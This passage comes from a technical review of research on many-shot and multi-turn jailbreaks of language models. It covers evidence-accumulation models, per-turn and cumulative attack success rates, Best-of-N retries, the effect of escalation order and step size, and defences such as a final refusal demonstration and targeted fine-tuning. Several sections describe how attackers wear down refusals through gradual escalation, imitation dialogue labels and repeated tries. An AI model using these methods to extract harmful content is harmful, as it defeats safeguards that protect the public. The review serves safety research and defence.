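With the illustrative values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the evidence is $1.5\sqrt{N}$. The last column shows the effect of steering away from the behaviour strongly enough to lower the log odds by 3.

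| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability, steered by −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 64 | 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

Steering moves the crossover from 16 examples to 36. The first 4 examples add as much to the log odds as the next 12, but they raise the probability by only about 5 percentage points, while the next 12 raise it by 45. Someone who saw only the replies might conclude that the early examples had no effect.

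The rise from 5% to 95% takes a ninefold increase in examples here, which is not very abrupt. The rise becomes more abrupt as the prior gets smaller. With $b = -20$, the probability before any examples is about two in a billion. It reaches 5% at roughly 128 examples, 50% at 178 and 95% at 235, so the same rise takes less than a doubling of the number of examples. A model with stronger safety training could therefore look completely safe over a long range of prompt lengths and then become likely to fail within a fairly narrow range.

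### How well the model predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of questions that ask whether a model would say a given statement. Each set represented a persona that models normally reject: psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism, and the view that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

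They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with 0 to 128 examples and many steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random selections of examples. They then fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona.

The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. For a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98, and the model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

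In these tests, the researchers held out only a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and kept every prompt length in the fitting data. The result shows that the formula can predict what happens at a new steering strength. It doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of 128 examples from tests with 16, which would be more useful to a developer. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get when many of the values are close to 0 or 1, because any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place will correlate well with them.

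These tests don't show whether the change within a single sequence is gradual or sudden, which matters for the basin account, because the formula fits the averages better than the individual results, as Bigelow and colleagues note. If each selection of examples had its own threshold at which the model switched suddenly from one answer to the other, and these thresholds varied, the average over 100 selections would still be a smooth S-shaped curve. Plotting the sequences separately would show which kind of change occurs.

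The formula also differs from the power law that inspired part of it. At large $N$, its negative log-likelihood is roughly $e^{-(a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})}$, which falls faster than any power of $N$. The two curves can look alike over the prompt lengths that researchers have tested and still diverge for much longer prompts.

Steering too strongly made the answers random, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini, and in the others it usually worked at only one or a few layers.

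### From personas to harmful instructions

Bigelow and colleagues present the formula as a prediction about many-shot jailbreaking, but their experiments don't test it on requests for harmful instructions. They measured whether a model adopts a persona, for example by saying "yes" to a statement that a psychopath might make. That answer is a single token, and the model can give it without having to overcome a refusal. A set of harmful instructions is hundreds of tokens long, and the model could begin to comply and then stop. The formula also worked outside personas, with a held-out correlation of 0.96 on a task where the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

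The study by Arora and colleagues is more relevant because it includes harmful requests and a model with 405 billion parameters, but their formula had no clear advantage over the others on real models.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026. More recent work on long prompts suggests that a smooth rise may not be universal. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), many-shot prompts used for comparison succeeded in 12.5% to 50% of cases across four models. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), results for Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters vary irregularly from one condition to the next. Commercial services can also screen a prompt before the model receives it, and a formula for the model alone doesn't account for that screening.

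### How accumulated evidence differs from a basin

Bigelow and colleagues describe their results as "distinct phases" with a boundary between them. In the evidence model, this boundary is the set of points where the log odds are zero, and it does not separate two basins. If a prompt brings the log odds to 0.1 and the examples stop, the log odds stay at 0.1. In the toy model with two basins, a state just past the boundary keeps moving towards compliance by itself. The evidence model also has no restoring force on the refusal side, so an example too weak to change the reply still adds to the total evidence.

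In the toy model, a weak enough push stalls however often the attacker repeats it. In the evidence model with $\alpha$ below 1, the total evidence has no upper limit, so enough examples will overcome any finite prior. Anil and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023): if a language model does Bayesian inference over its prompt, some long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. The maximum prompt length could still protect the model. So could a fast enough decline in the value of later examples ($\alpha$ above 1), because their total then approaches a limit that may be too small to overcome the prior.

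The evidence model also lacks the path dependence of a system with two basins. It includes the number of examples and the strength of steering, but not how those values were reached.

Few many-shot experiments have tested these differences. Researchers usually place the target request directly after the last example. They could test for a restoring force by putting neutral exchanges between the two and checking whether the probability of compliance falls back. They would also need to compare this with putting the neutral exchanges before the examples, because extra text could weaken the effect in either position.

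Many-shot prompts also fit the evidence account better than gradual escalation does. An invented reply that answers a harmful question is strong evidence for a compliant assistant, because a careful one would have refused. The early replies in a Crescendo attack answer harmless questions, which careful and compliant assistants both do, so they provide almost no evidence of which one is speaking. This evidence can start to accumulate only when the model gives replies that a careful assistant might have withheld. The harmless opening must help in some other way, for instance by supplying material for later requests.

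### Activations, order and a final refusal

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the activations on a fixed harmful request changed in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they put more examples before it. They recorded the activation at the request's last token and plotted it in two dimensions, using axes fitted to harmful and harmless requests without examples. With one example, the request lay among the harmful ones. It moved progressively closer to the harmless ones with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it lay on the harmless side.

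A many-shot prompt seems to move a request out of the refusal region, while the evidence on Crescendo doesn't clearly show that gradual escalation does the same. But long conversations can also move activations for reasons unrelated to harm. Putting 16 harmless exchanges before the same request would show how much of the movement comes from length alone.

Chen and colleagues call the movement nearly linear and take it as a sign that each example adds a small displacement. But their measurements double the number of examples at each step. If the steps on the plot are about equal, going from 8 to 16 examples moved the activation about as far as going from 1 to 2. That would match the evidence model, in which each additional example has less effect.

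They explain the movement differently, as implicit fine-tuning. On this view, reading $N$ harmful examples has about the same effect on the activations as briefly training the weights on them. The argument assumes that the effect is small enough for a linear approximation. Their formula for the change in activation averages over the examples, so 16 similar examples produce the same displacement as one, unless the effective learning rate grows with $N$. The formula therefore doesn't yet explain why more examples have a stronger effect, which was the question they set out to answer.

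Chen and colleagues' defence is more informative about the basin and evidence accounts. After the attacker's prompt, it adds one fixed exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They report that this greatly reduces the success of many-shot and other context-based attacks, with little loss of usefulness. They tested it on the two open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model that adds up evidence without regard to order can't easily explain such a strong effect. When some examples count against the behaviour, the formula of Bigelow and colleagues multiplies $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$ by the number of examples in favour minus the number against. In the worked example, adding one refusal to the 36 compliant examples lowers the probability of compliance only from 95% to 93%, wherever the refusal appears in the prompt.

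The refusal may count for much more than one example because safety training has made the model especially sensitive to refusals, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or because it comes last. In these models, later text doesn't change the activations at earlier tokens, so a refusal that comes after the harmful request can't pull the request's activation back, which is how they describe its effect. It has to act where the reply begins.

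Comparing this with an earlier defence suggests that position does matter. Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and the warnings weren't examples. A cleaner test would move the same refusal between the beginning, middle and end of the same prompt. An equal effect at each position would support the view that evidence simply adds up. A much stronger effect at the end would mean that recent text counts for more, which could happen with or without basins.

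### Changing the slope

If training can only lower the prior, a long enough prompt will always defeat the training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can also reduce or remove the effect of further examples, at least in prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, the longest they tested.

Their method combines input sanitisation with fine-tuning. Sanitisation removes from the user's text the special markers that separate speakers' messages, so an attacker has to imitate a dialogue with other labels. The fine-tuning uses about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some in which the model receives a many-shot attack and replies properly. Half of these attacks use imitation labels.

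The researchers plotted the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood against the logarithm of the number of examples, so a negative slope means that more examples make the harmful reply more likely. On a set of insults, the slope was −0.013 before training and +0.001 afterwards. The slope after training was also slightly positive on two sets of harmful requests that the training hadn't used. On the remaining set it was still −0.011, even though the model had trained on other examples from that set. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on this set would begin at around 256 examples, which would need a prompt about four times as long as the model could take.

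Fine-tuning also improved the replies. With 48 examples, judges found 3–4% of the original model's replies on the insults set appropriate, and 97–100% of the fine-tuned model's. Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all jailbreaks on the other three sets, but on insults it raised appropriate replies only to 27–46%. The researchers suspect that this small model couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar labels, in which case sanitisation would help larger models less.

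In the evidence model, a slope near zero corresponds to a $\gamma$ near zero, so harmful examples no longer count in favour of compliance. The language model could still learn from examples in general, and did as well as before on a number task that it could solve only by inferring the rule from the prompt. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. The main drawback was style, since judges comparing ordinary conversations side by side preferred the original model's replies.

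These results contradict those of Anil and colleagues, who found that training did not change the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the imitation labels in their training data, without which the protection didn't generalise. The studies also used attacks of different lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the set, and tested on no more than 48. Their slope may therefore be flat only over the range covered by training. They consider this possibility and think training on longer attacks might solve the problem, but finding out would require testing the model on prompts much longer than those it was trained on.

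Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering as a defence, but it was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt the model's ordinary use of its prompt. This doesn't conflict with Bigelow and colleagues' success in moving the crossovers by steering, because they steered along the persona that the examples demonstrated. Ackerman and Panickssery instead used vectors meant to help the model tell its own text from the user's, so that it would not mistake the invented replies for its own.

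## How attack success grows with the number of turns

A longer many-shot prompt adds evidence before a single final request. An extra turn in a conversation lengthens the transcript, which may change how the model responds, but it also gives the model another chance to produce an unsafe reply. Reported success rates for multi-turn attacks usually combine the two effects.

### Per-turn and cumulative rates

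The per-turn rate is the chance that the model's reply at a given turn is unsafe. The cumulative rate is the chance that at least one reply up to that turn is unsafe. If every reply has the same probability $p$ of being unsafe, independently of the others, the cumulative rate after $k$ replies is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each reply independently has a probability $p = 5\%$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 26% after 6 replies and 93% after 51. The 51st reply is no more likely to be unsafe than the first, and 51 separate one-turn conversations would give the same cumulative rate. A graph of that rate would still suggest that the model is fairly safe in short conversations and almost certain to fail in long ones.

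Another useful measure is the first-failure rate, which is the chance of an unsafe reply at a given turn if every earlier reply was safe. Suppose this rate is always 5%, but a model that has given one unsafe reply gives only unsafe replies from then on. The per-turn rate then climbs from 5% to 26% to 93%, because every conversation that has failed once keeps counting as a failure. So a rising per-turn rate may mean that the model's resistance wears down before it fails, or that its resistance is constant and its failures persist. The toy model with two basins and random fluctuations would produce something close to the second pattern.

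Any of these rates can also rise because the user asks for worse things. In gradual escalation this happens by design. The opening messages are harmless, so no answer to them could count as a success, and those turns aren't really tries. The formula for independent tries therefore suits a user who pursues the same request at every turn better than it suits Crescendo.

### Fifty-one replies under pressure

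Salmani and Lewis ran conversations close to that case, with a second copy of each model acting as a persistent user. The user kept seeking either specialised medical advice or dangerous information about building weapons. They number messages rather than turns, starting with the opening request at depth 0. The assistant's replies are at odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st.

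The short conversations formed complete trees. The assistant wrote two replies to the opening request, the user wrote two follow-ups to each, and so on to depth 11, which gave 2,048 dialogues per tree. There were ten trees for each model and request. The long conversations were 2,500 unbranched dialogues for each model and request, because trees of depth 101 would be too large to build. The table gives the share of replies that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled safe.

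| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are per-turn rates, so independent tries with a constant $p$ can't explain the decline, because they would keep the share of safe replies level however long the conversation. This share starts to fall at around depth 3 or 4, and the decline then slows.

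The starting values are less certain than the others. Each tree begins with two replies, so the first column appears to be based on 20 replies per row, which is consistent with all its entries being multiples of 5%. A model that gave 20 safe replies out of 20 could still have a true rate of safe replies as low as 83%. But the later rates are so much lower that this uncertainty doesn't change the main finding.

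Salmani and Lewis kept counting after the first unsafe reply. For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical request, the share of unsafe replies rises from 10% to 54% and then to 72%. A two-state Markov chain that starts in the safe state gives nearly the same shares (15%, 54% and 71%) if a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one with probability 15%, and an unsafe reply by a safe one with probability 6%. Both probabilities stay constant throughout the conversation.

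Three points can't confirm such a chain, and one of the plots shows safety falling further near the end, long after the chain would have levelled off. Still, these averages are roughly what we'd see if resistance never weakened before the first failure. Permanent failures would fit less well, because with a constant first-failure rate of 10%, they would make 99.5% of replies unsafe by the 51st, well above the observed 72%.

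A researcher could settle much of this by using the labelled conversations to calculate the first-failure rate at each turn and how often a safe reply follows an unsafe one. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations consider the time to the first unsafe reply and the model's recovery after partial compliance.

The user could also have contributed to the growth in attack success, because it wrote each message in response to the assistant's last reply. From about depth 30 or 40, the classifier labelled roughly half or more of these messages safe, but a user can become more skilful without becoming more explicit. A better control would measure $p_t$, the chance that the model complies with the target request now, by sending the opening request word for word in copies of the conversation at different depths. If $p_t$ rose, something in the transcript would have changed how the model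 responds to the same words.

The classifier that judges the replies could also account for part of the decline. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly adversarial conversation may influence how it scores a reply. If it flags harmless replies more often in hostile conversations, safety will seem to decline even when the replies haven't changed. A constant error rate, by contrast, would shift the whole curve up or down without necessarily making it fall over time. The experiment also used only two requests, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

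### How much comes from extra attempts

Multi-turn attacks might work mainly because they get more attempts. After a refusal, an attacking program can rephrase, go back a few turns or start again.

The comparison of five attacks by Zhang and colleagues shows how far this is true. The larger budget allowed up to 50 interactions with the target model, and the smaller one allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows the percentage of target requests for which each attack succeeded against GPT-5. The third column of figures is calculated from the first. It gives the success rate for five ten-interaction tries if the tries were independent and every request were equally difficult.

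| Attack | At most 10 interactions | Up to 50 | Calculated for five tries | At most 10, three judges must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 24.8 | 24.1 | 76.0 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 45.9 | 81.1 | 95.4 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 15.1 | 35.2 | 55.9 | 10.7 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 65.4 | 71.1 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 31.8 | 56.6 | 85.2 | 25.2 |

Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming do far better with the larger budget. Zhang and colleagues explain that these are the attacks designed to exploit it, by backtracking repeatedly, switching to a different approach or restarting with a new strategy. Much of their advertised strength therefore comes from search. Crescendo gains nothing from the larger budget and still has one of the two highest success rates when three judges must agree. The sceptic's explanation therefore fits the other three attacks much better than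 it fits Crescendo.

All five results for the larger budget fall below the calculated figures. An attack may stop before it has used all 50 interactions, and many of the extra interactions continue an existing conversation instead of starting a fresh try. The calculation also makes the serious mistake of assuming that every request is equally difficult.

Zhang and colleagues also compared repeated runs of two attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. Crescendo's message writer followed the same general strategy every time, so its runs differed only by chance, while X-Teaming's writer received a different, pre-planned strategy for each run. Crescendo's success rate was already high after the first few runs. X-Teaming's rose more slowly and ended at about the same level. Planning a new strategy for each run seems to have added little beyond repeating a good one.

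The content of the messages also matters a great deal. Replacing Crescendo's message writer with those of the other attacks reduced success substantially, while changing the other components had smaller effects. The two strongest writers compose each message after seeing the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages before the conversation starts. The drop in success rules out the simplest version of the sceptic's view, that only the number of attempts matters. It is still compatible with a more careful version, because a better message may have a higher $p$.

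### Repeated tries at easy and hard requests

The clearest data on repeated tries come from attacks that involve no conversation. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent a model many versions of the same request, each in a fresh context, until one got a harmful reply. Each version had random, superficial alterations that left it readable. With 10,000 versions per request, the method worked for 78% of 159 requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% on GPT-4o. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without alterations, worked for 0.6%. These models are now well out of date, but researchers still discuss how success grows with the number of tries.

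If $A(N)$ is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ tries, Hughes and colleagues found that

$$-\log A(N) \approx aN^{-b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to each model. They could fit this power law to the first 1,000 tries and predict the success rate after as many as 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio.

They also sent successful prompts again, unchanged, and got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. So most of these prompts had raised the chance of compliance without making it reliable, and their original success was partly luck. The same check would be valuable for multi-turn attacks. A researcher could take the transcript of a successful attack up to the user's last message and sample the final reply a hundred times. If 95 of the replies complied, the conversation would have reached a state of reliable compliance, and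 if only 20 did, the original success would owe a lot to luck.

The power law is puzzling, because independent tries at a single request don't produce one. The chance that all $k$ tries fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle by looking at how $p$ varies between requests. If $f(p)$ describes how the single-try success rates are distributed, the average failure rate after $k$ tries is

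$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is $1/(k+1)$, which gives an average failure rate of 50% after one try, 14% after 6 and 1.9% after 51. If every request instead had a success rate of exactly 50%, the failure rate would be 1.6% after 6 tries and practically zero after 51. The average falls slowly in the first case because, after many tries, most of the requests that still haven't succeeded have a tiny $p$.

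Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears only if $f(p)$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, so there must be enough extremely hard requests. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, the failure rate for each request fell exponentially. The attack broke every request to Llama 3 8B within the budget, so that model had no tail of very hard requests, and its overall curve fell faster than a power law.

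Fixed multi-turn scripts behave similarly. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,389 attack conversations with prewritten user messages and ran them up to ten times on each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the classifier LLaMA Guard as judge, 68.2% of the scripts succeeded on a single run, 91.3% within five runs and 93.8% within ten. If every script had the same 68.2% chance of success on each run, 99.7% would have succeeded within five.

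Unequal difficulty can also make the first-failure rate fall from one try to the next. In the example with evenly spread success rates, half of the requests succeed on the first try, a third of the remaining requests succeed on the second, and a quarter of those still left succeed on the third. The rate falls because the easier requests tend to drop out first, not because the model becomes more resistant.

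If each request has a constant probability of causing a failure at every turn, a mixture of easy and hard requests can make the first-failure rate fall over time but never rise. So if researchers held the user's message fixed and conversations that hadn't yet failed became more likely to fail with each turn, constant probabilities couldn't explain it. This would be better evidence of movement than any cumulative curve, although it wouldn't distinguish an approach to a basin boundary from a steady accumulation of evidence.

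### A model of repeated tries with two basins

Since these results come from separate tries, they might seem to have little to do with basins. But Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, explains them with a physical model that has a safe basin and an unsafe one. Each reply starts in the safe basin, and a jailbreak succeeds if the model crosses a barrier into the unsafe basin while writing. For request $b$ and altered version $a$, the chance of crossing is

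$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right).$$

$\alpha_b$ is a barrier that depends only on the request, and $\eta_{b,a}$ is a further barrier that varies randomly between altered versions of the request. $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The form of the equation comes from the physics of chemical reactions, where the chance of crossing an energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. For example, if $\alpha = 2$, $\eta = 1$ and $T = 1$, the chance is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. The chance of at least one success would then be 26% with six replies to this prompt, as calculated earlier, and 93% with 51.

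Five numbers describe each model: the average and spread of $\alpha_b$ across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the typical size of $\eta_{b,a}$, and the correlation between the two. Biroli fitted these numbers for two Qwen models using up to 100 altered versions of each request, then predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 versions. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average. Feng and colleagues' power-law model was off by a factor of about 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger.

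Biroli disputes that the growth follows a fixed power law. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent should keep increasing with the number of tries. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand tries. Other researchers had reported that the growth eventually becomes exponential, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of requests in the test set. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest request, the average follows that one request. A larger test set would delay this change.

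Separating the two barriers has some independent support. The model divides only $\eta$ by the temperature $T$, so data collected at one temperature give specific predictions for others. Its prediction errors were about four to seven times smaller than those of a version that divided both barriers by $T$.

The success of this model doesn't support the account of gradual attacks as movement between basins, although the two share vocabulary. Every attempt starts again in the safe basin, and the equation has no term for the history of a conversation, so earlier crossings don't affect later ones. The model therefore can't explain why a language model would keep complying at the next turn. Biroli says the framework doesn't describe iterative attacks, which use the results of earlier attempts to design later ones.

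Biroli also looked for the two basins in the activations of one Qwen model and found two separate groups of replies along a "safety" direction. But this direction came from comparing replies the judge had labelled safe with those it had labelled unsafe, and the plot gives the two groups equal weight. A direction chosen to separate two groups will often show two clusters, whether or not anything draws the activations towards them.

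The fitted barriers also depend heavily on the judge. In a blind check of one model's replies, human readers agreed with the main judge on only 14% of the replies it flagged as harmful, and with a stricter judge on 79%. The predictions remained accurate under the stricter judge, so the shape of the curve seems more trustworthy than its level.

### One message against several

If a conversation does more than provide extra tries, an attack spread over several messages should succeed more often than a single message with the same content. The evidence on this is mixed. An early comparison, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), found that the same content could produce different outcomes when sent in one message or in several, and that protection against either format didn't guarantee protection against the other. This doesn't show that several messages are always more dangerous.

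Song and colleagues report that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks on the same requests, and that the gap widened between two and six turns. The comparison favours the multi-turn attacks because the researchers selected them for success. They trained programs to write attack conversations, tested the conversations on several open models, and kept those with an average success rate of at least 75%. Another program rewrote borderline conversations. The single-turn attacks came from a different tool and did not go through this selection.

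The largest gains highlighted, up to 44.8% in six-turn conversations, are for the five categories of request with the lowest single-turn success. Some of these categories will have scored lowest partly by bad luck, so we'd expect them to show higher success in any second measurement, even a single-turn one.

In a smaller experiment that was not limited to successful conversations, Song and colleagues took 50 requests unlike those in the collection and had their trained programs turn each into conversations of different lengths. The table shows the success rate on one run.

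| Target model | Original request alone | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than the single request on all three models, but only slightly more often on DeepSeek. Going beyond six turns raised the success rate by one or two percentage points on two models and lowered it by six on the third. With 50 requests, a rate of 8% means four successes, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The programs had also trained mostly on conversations of two to six turns, so longer ones strayed further from the original request, which may have hidden a benefit of length.

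Even the improvement over a single message could come from the wording rather than the number of turns, because the single message was the plain request, while programs trained to write attacks produced the conversations. Sending the final message without the earlier conversation would separate the two effects more directly.

Song and colleagues also found that the measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. On the DeepSeek model, LLaMA Guard counted 83.3% of the attacks in the main collection as successful on the first run, while GPT-4o-mini counted 26.6%. When humans checked a sample, they found that LLaMA Guard had flagged 60% of the DeepSeek model's harmless replies as unsafe, but only 2.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Since the error rate varies this much between models, it could also vary between early and late replies. This is a reason for caution about Salmani and Lewis's results,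 even though they used a newer version of the classifier.

### Results for frontier models

The turn-by-turn measurements above come from open models with 3 to 26 billion parameters. For the most capable commercial models, the published evidence is mostly overall success rates and developers' summaries of their own tests.

GPT-5, released in 2025, resisted many of the attacks that worked on older systems, but the measured success rate depends on which model judges the responses. Song and colleagues tested GPT-5 on four earlier collections of multi-turn attacks. The success rate per collection ranged from 0.6% to 8.7% with LLaMA Guard as the judge, and from 42.2% to 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini. A new set of 880 conversations, developed against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, had higher success rates under both judges, at 32.4% and 54.9% respectively. Attacks developed on a model that anyone can download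 can therefore transfer to a commercial one.

Success rates for commercial systems may also depend on safeguards outside the model. Zhang and colleagues tested their strongest combination of attack components on 21 models and caution that separate classifiers, prompt filters and monitoring can affect the results for proprietary ones. If a filter blocks a message at turn eight, the outcome doesn't show whether the model's own tendency to refuse had changed by then.

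Developers' reports from 2026 describe multi-turn safety as roughly stable between models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the model behaved much like Claude Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Claude Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted in conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour. It gave fewer failed and borderline replies than its predecessor in new multi-turn tests on elections. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai improved its handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Comparing two models doesn't show whether either becomes less safe as a conversation goes on, since both could decline at the same rate.

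Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5, released a month earlier, to reflect changes in how attackers behave. The model performed comparably to Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall, but it tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. In a gradual attack, an early objection could matter more than a late one because it comes before the model has written the material that the final request needs.

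## Which routes through a conversation succeed

Two conversations can have the same length and the same target request, yet one succeeds and the other fails. If an attack works by moving the conversation from one basin to another, its success should depend on the route, meaning the sequence of user messages. Someone who knew where the boundary between the basins lay should be able to predict whether a route will cross it.

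### What a prediction has to beat

Almost any theory can explain why a route succeeded after the fact. To test a theory, a researcher has to use it to rank untried routes by how likely they are to succeed. That ranking also has to be more accurate than one based only on the subject of the request, the wording of the final message and the number of tries.

A fair test of a theory compares routes to the same request, because differences in difficulty between requests can make a poor theory look good. Suppose that 90% of routes succeed for half of the target requests, and 10% for the other half. Ranking routes only by how easy their target request is would give an AUROC of 0.90 over all the routes, but only 0.5 among routes to any single request.

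Zhang and colleagues note that few studies have systematically compared multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions. Some experiments do change one feature of a route at a time, such as the order of its messages or the amount of history before the last message.

### Order and step size

Li and colleagues tested whether gradual escalation succeeds more often than repeating the request. In one condition, the attacker repeated the target request after each refusal, with small changes of wording. In another, a conversation of similar length began with safe, related subjects and then escalated. The table shows success rates in per cent.

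| Target model | One direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repetition added only two to six percentage points, so neither extra tries nor extra length can explain the success of escalation here. The comparison is a little unfair to repeated tries, though, because the repeated requests came in a single conversation where refusals built up in the transcript, whereas Best-of-N jailbreaking starts each try afresh. Also, the escalating attack was Foot-in-the-door, and Zhang and colleagues found that its measured success depends heavily on the judge.

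In a second experiment, Li and colleagues put a fixed number of preparatory questions, each labeled by how harmful it was, before each target request. They arranged the questions in rising order of harmfulness or in random order, or used only mild ones.

| Target model | Rising order | Random order | Mild questions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 24 | 96 |
| Vicuna-13B | 100 | 28 | 100 |
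| Llama-3 | 82 | 48 | 46 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 60 | 66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 66 | 48 |
| Mistral | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 94 | 96 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of a conversation matters in addition to its length. This describes Llama-3 well, but order made almost no difference for Qwen2. Random order worked poorly on the two Vicuna models, but mild questions worked as well as escalating ones, so escalation wasn't necessary. A random order can put a harmful question near the start, and the resulting refusal may have affected the rest of the conversation. Separately analyzing the random conversations that happened to start mildly would test this explanation.

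Every rate in this table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 target requests per model. With a sample that small, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance, but the gaps for Vicuna and Llama-3 are much too large to be.

The researchers also tested seven ways of dividing the increase in harmfulness among four steps, keeping the final level the same. Equal steps did best on average, with a final success rate of 90% across the seven models. On Llama-3, however, a schedule that ended with its largest step succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 68% for equal steps. On Qwen2, the same schedule succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 100% for equal steps. Swapping the last two steps of that schedule lowered the success rate on Llama-3 to 20% and raised it on Qwen2 to 74%.

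Ranking these routes by the Llama-3 finding that a large last step helps would give the wrong order for Qwen2. The basin account can fit both results by assigning the two models different boundaries and restoring forces, but predicting the results would require measuring those quantities first.

### Editing the history before a fixed request

The most direct evidence of path dependence comes from *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The researchers used their STAR framework to produce attack conversations and then edited the history while keeping the final request the same. Each kind of edit made the model comply less:

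- They shuffled the earlier passages, which lowered compliance substantially even though the text of each passage was unchanged.
- They shortened every passage to 50% or 30% of its length.
- They dropped all but the last one or two passages. Keeping two was worse than keeping one.
- They inserted a refusal. This had the strongest effect when it came late or took the place of the opening passage.

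The STAR paper concludes that the outcome depends on the conversation's path as well as its content. If so, the simple Bayesian model of many-shot prompts, in which order doesn't matter, can't describe these conversations.

But shuffling also damages coherence, and a model that can't tell what a message refers to may give a useless answer. The judge in the STAR experiments scored replies from 1 to 5, with 5 for full compliance, so confusion and caution could both lower the score. Shuffling harmless conversations in the same way would show how much of the loss comes from confusion. Shortened passages, which break off partway through, need the same control.

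Another problem is that STAR uses feedback from the judge to choose the next message, which selects for conversations that suit this particular model. Almost any edit would probably make them work less well. A comparison with trivial edits, such as rewording one harmless sentence, would show how fragile the conversations were to begin with.

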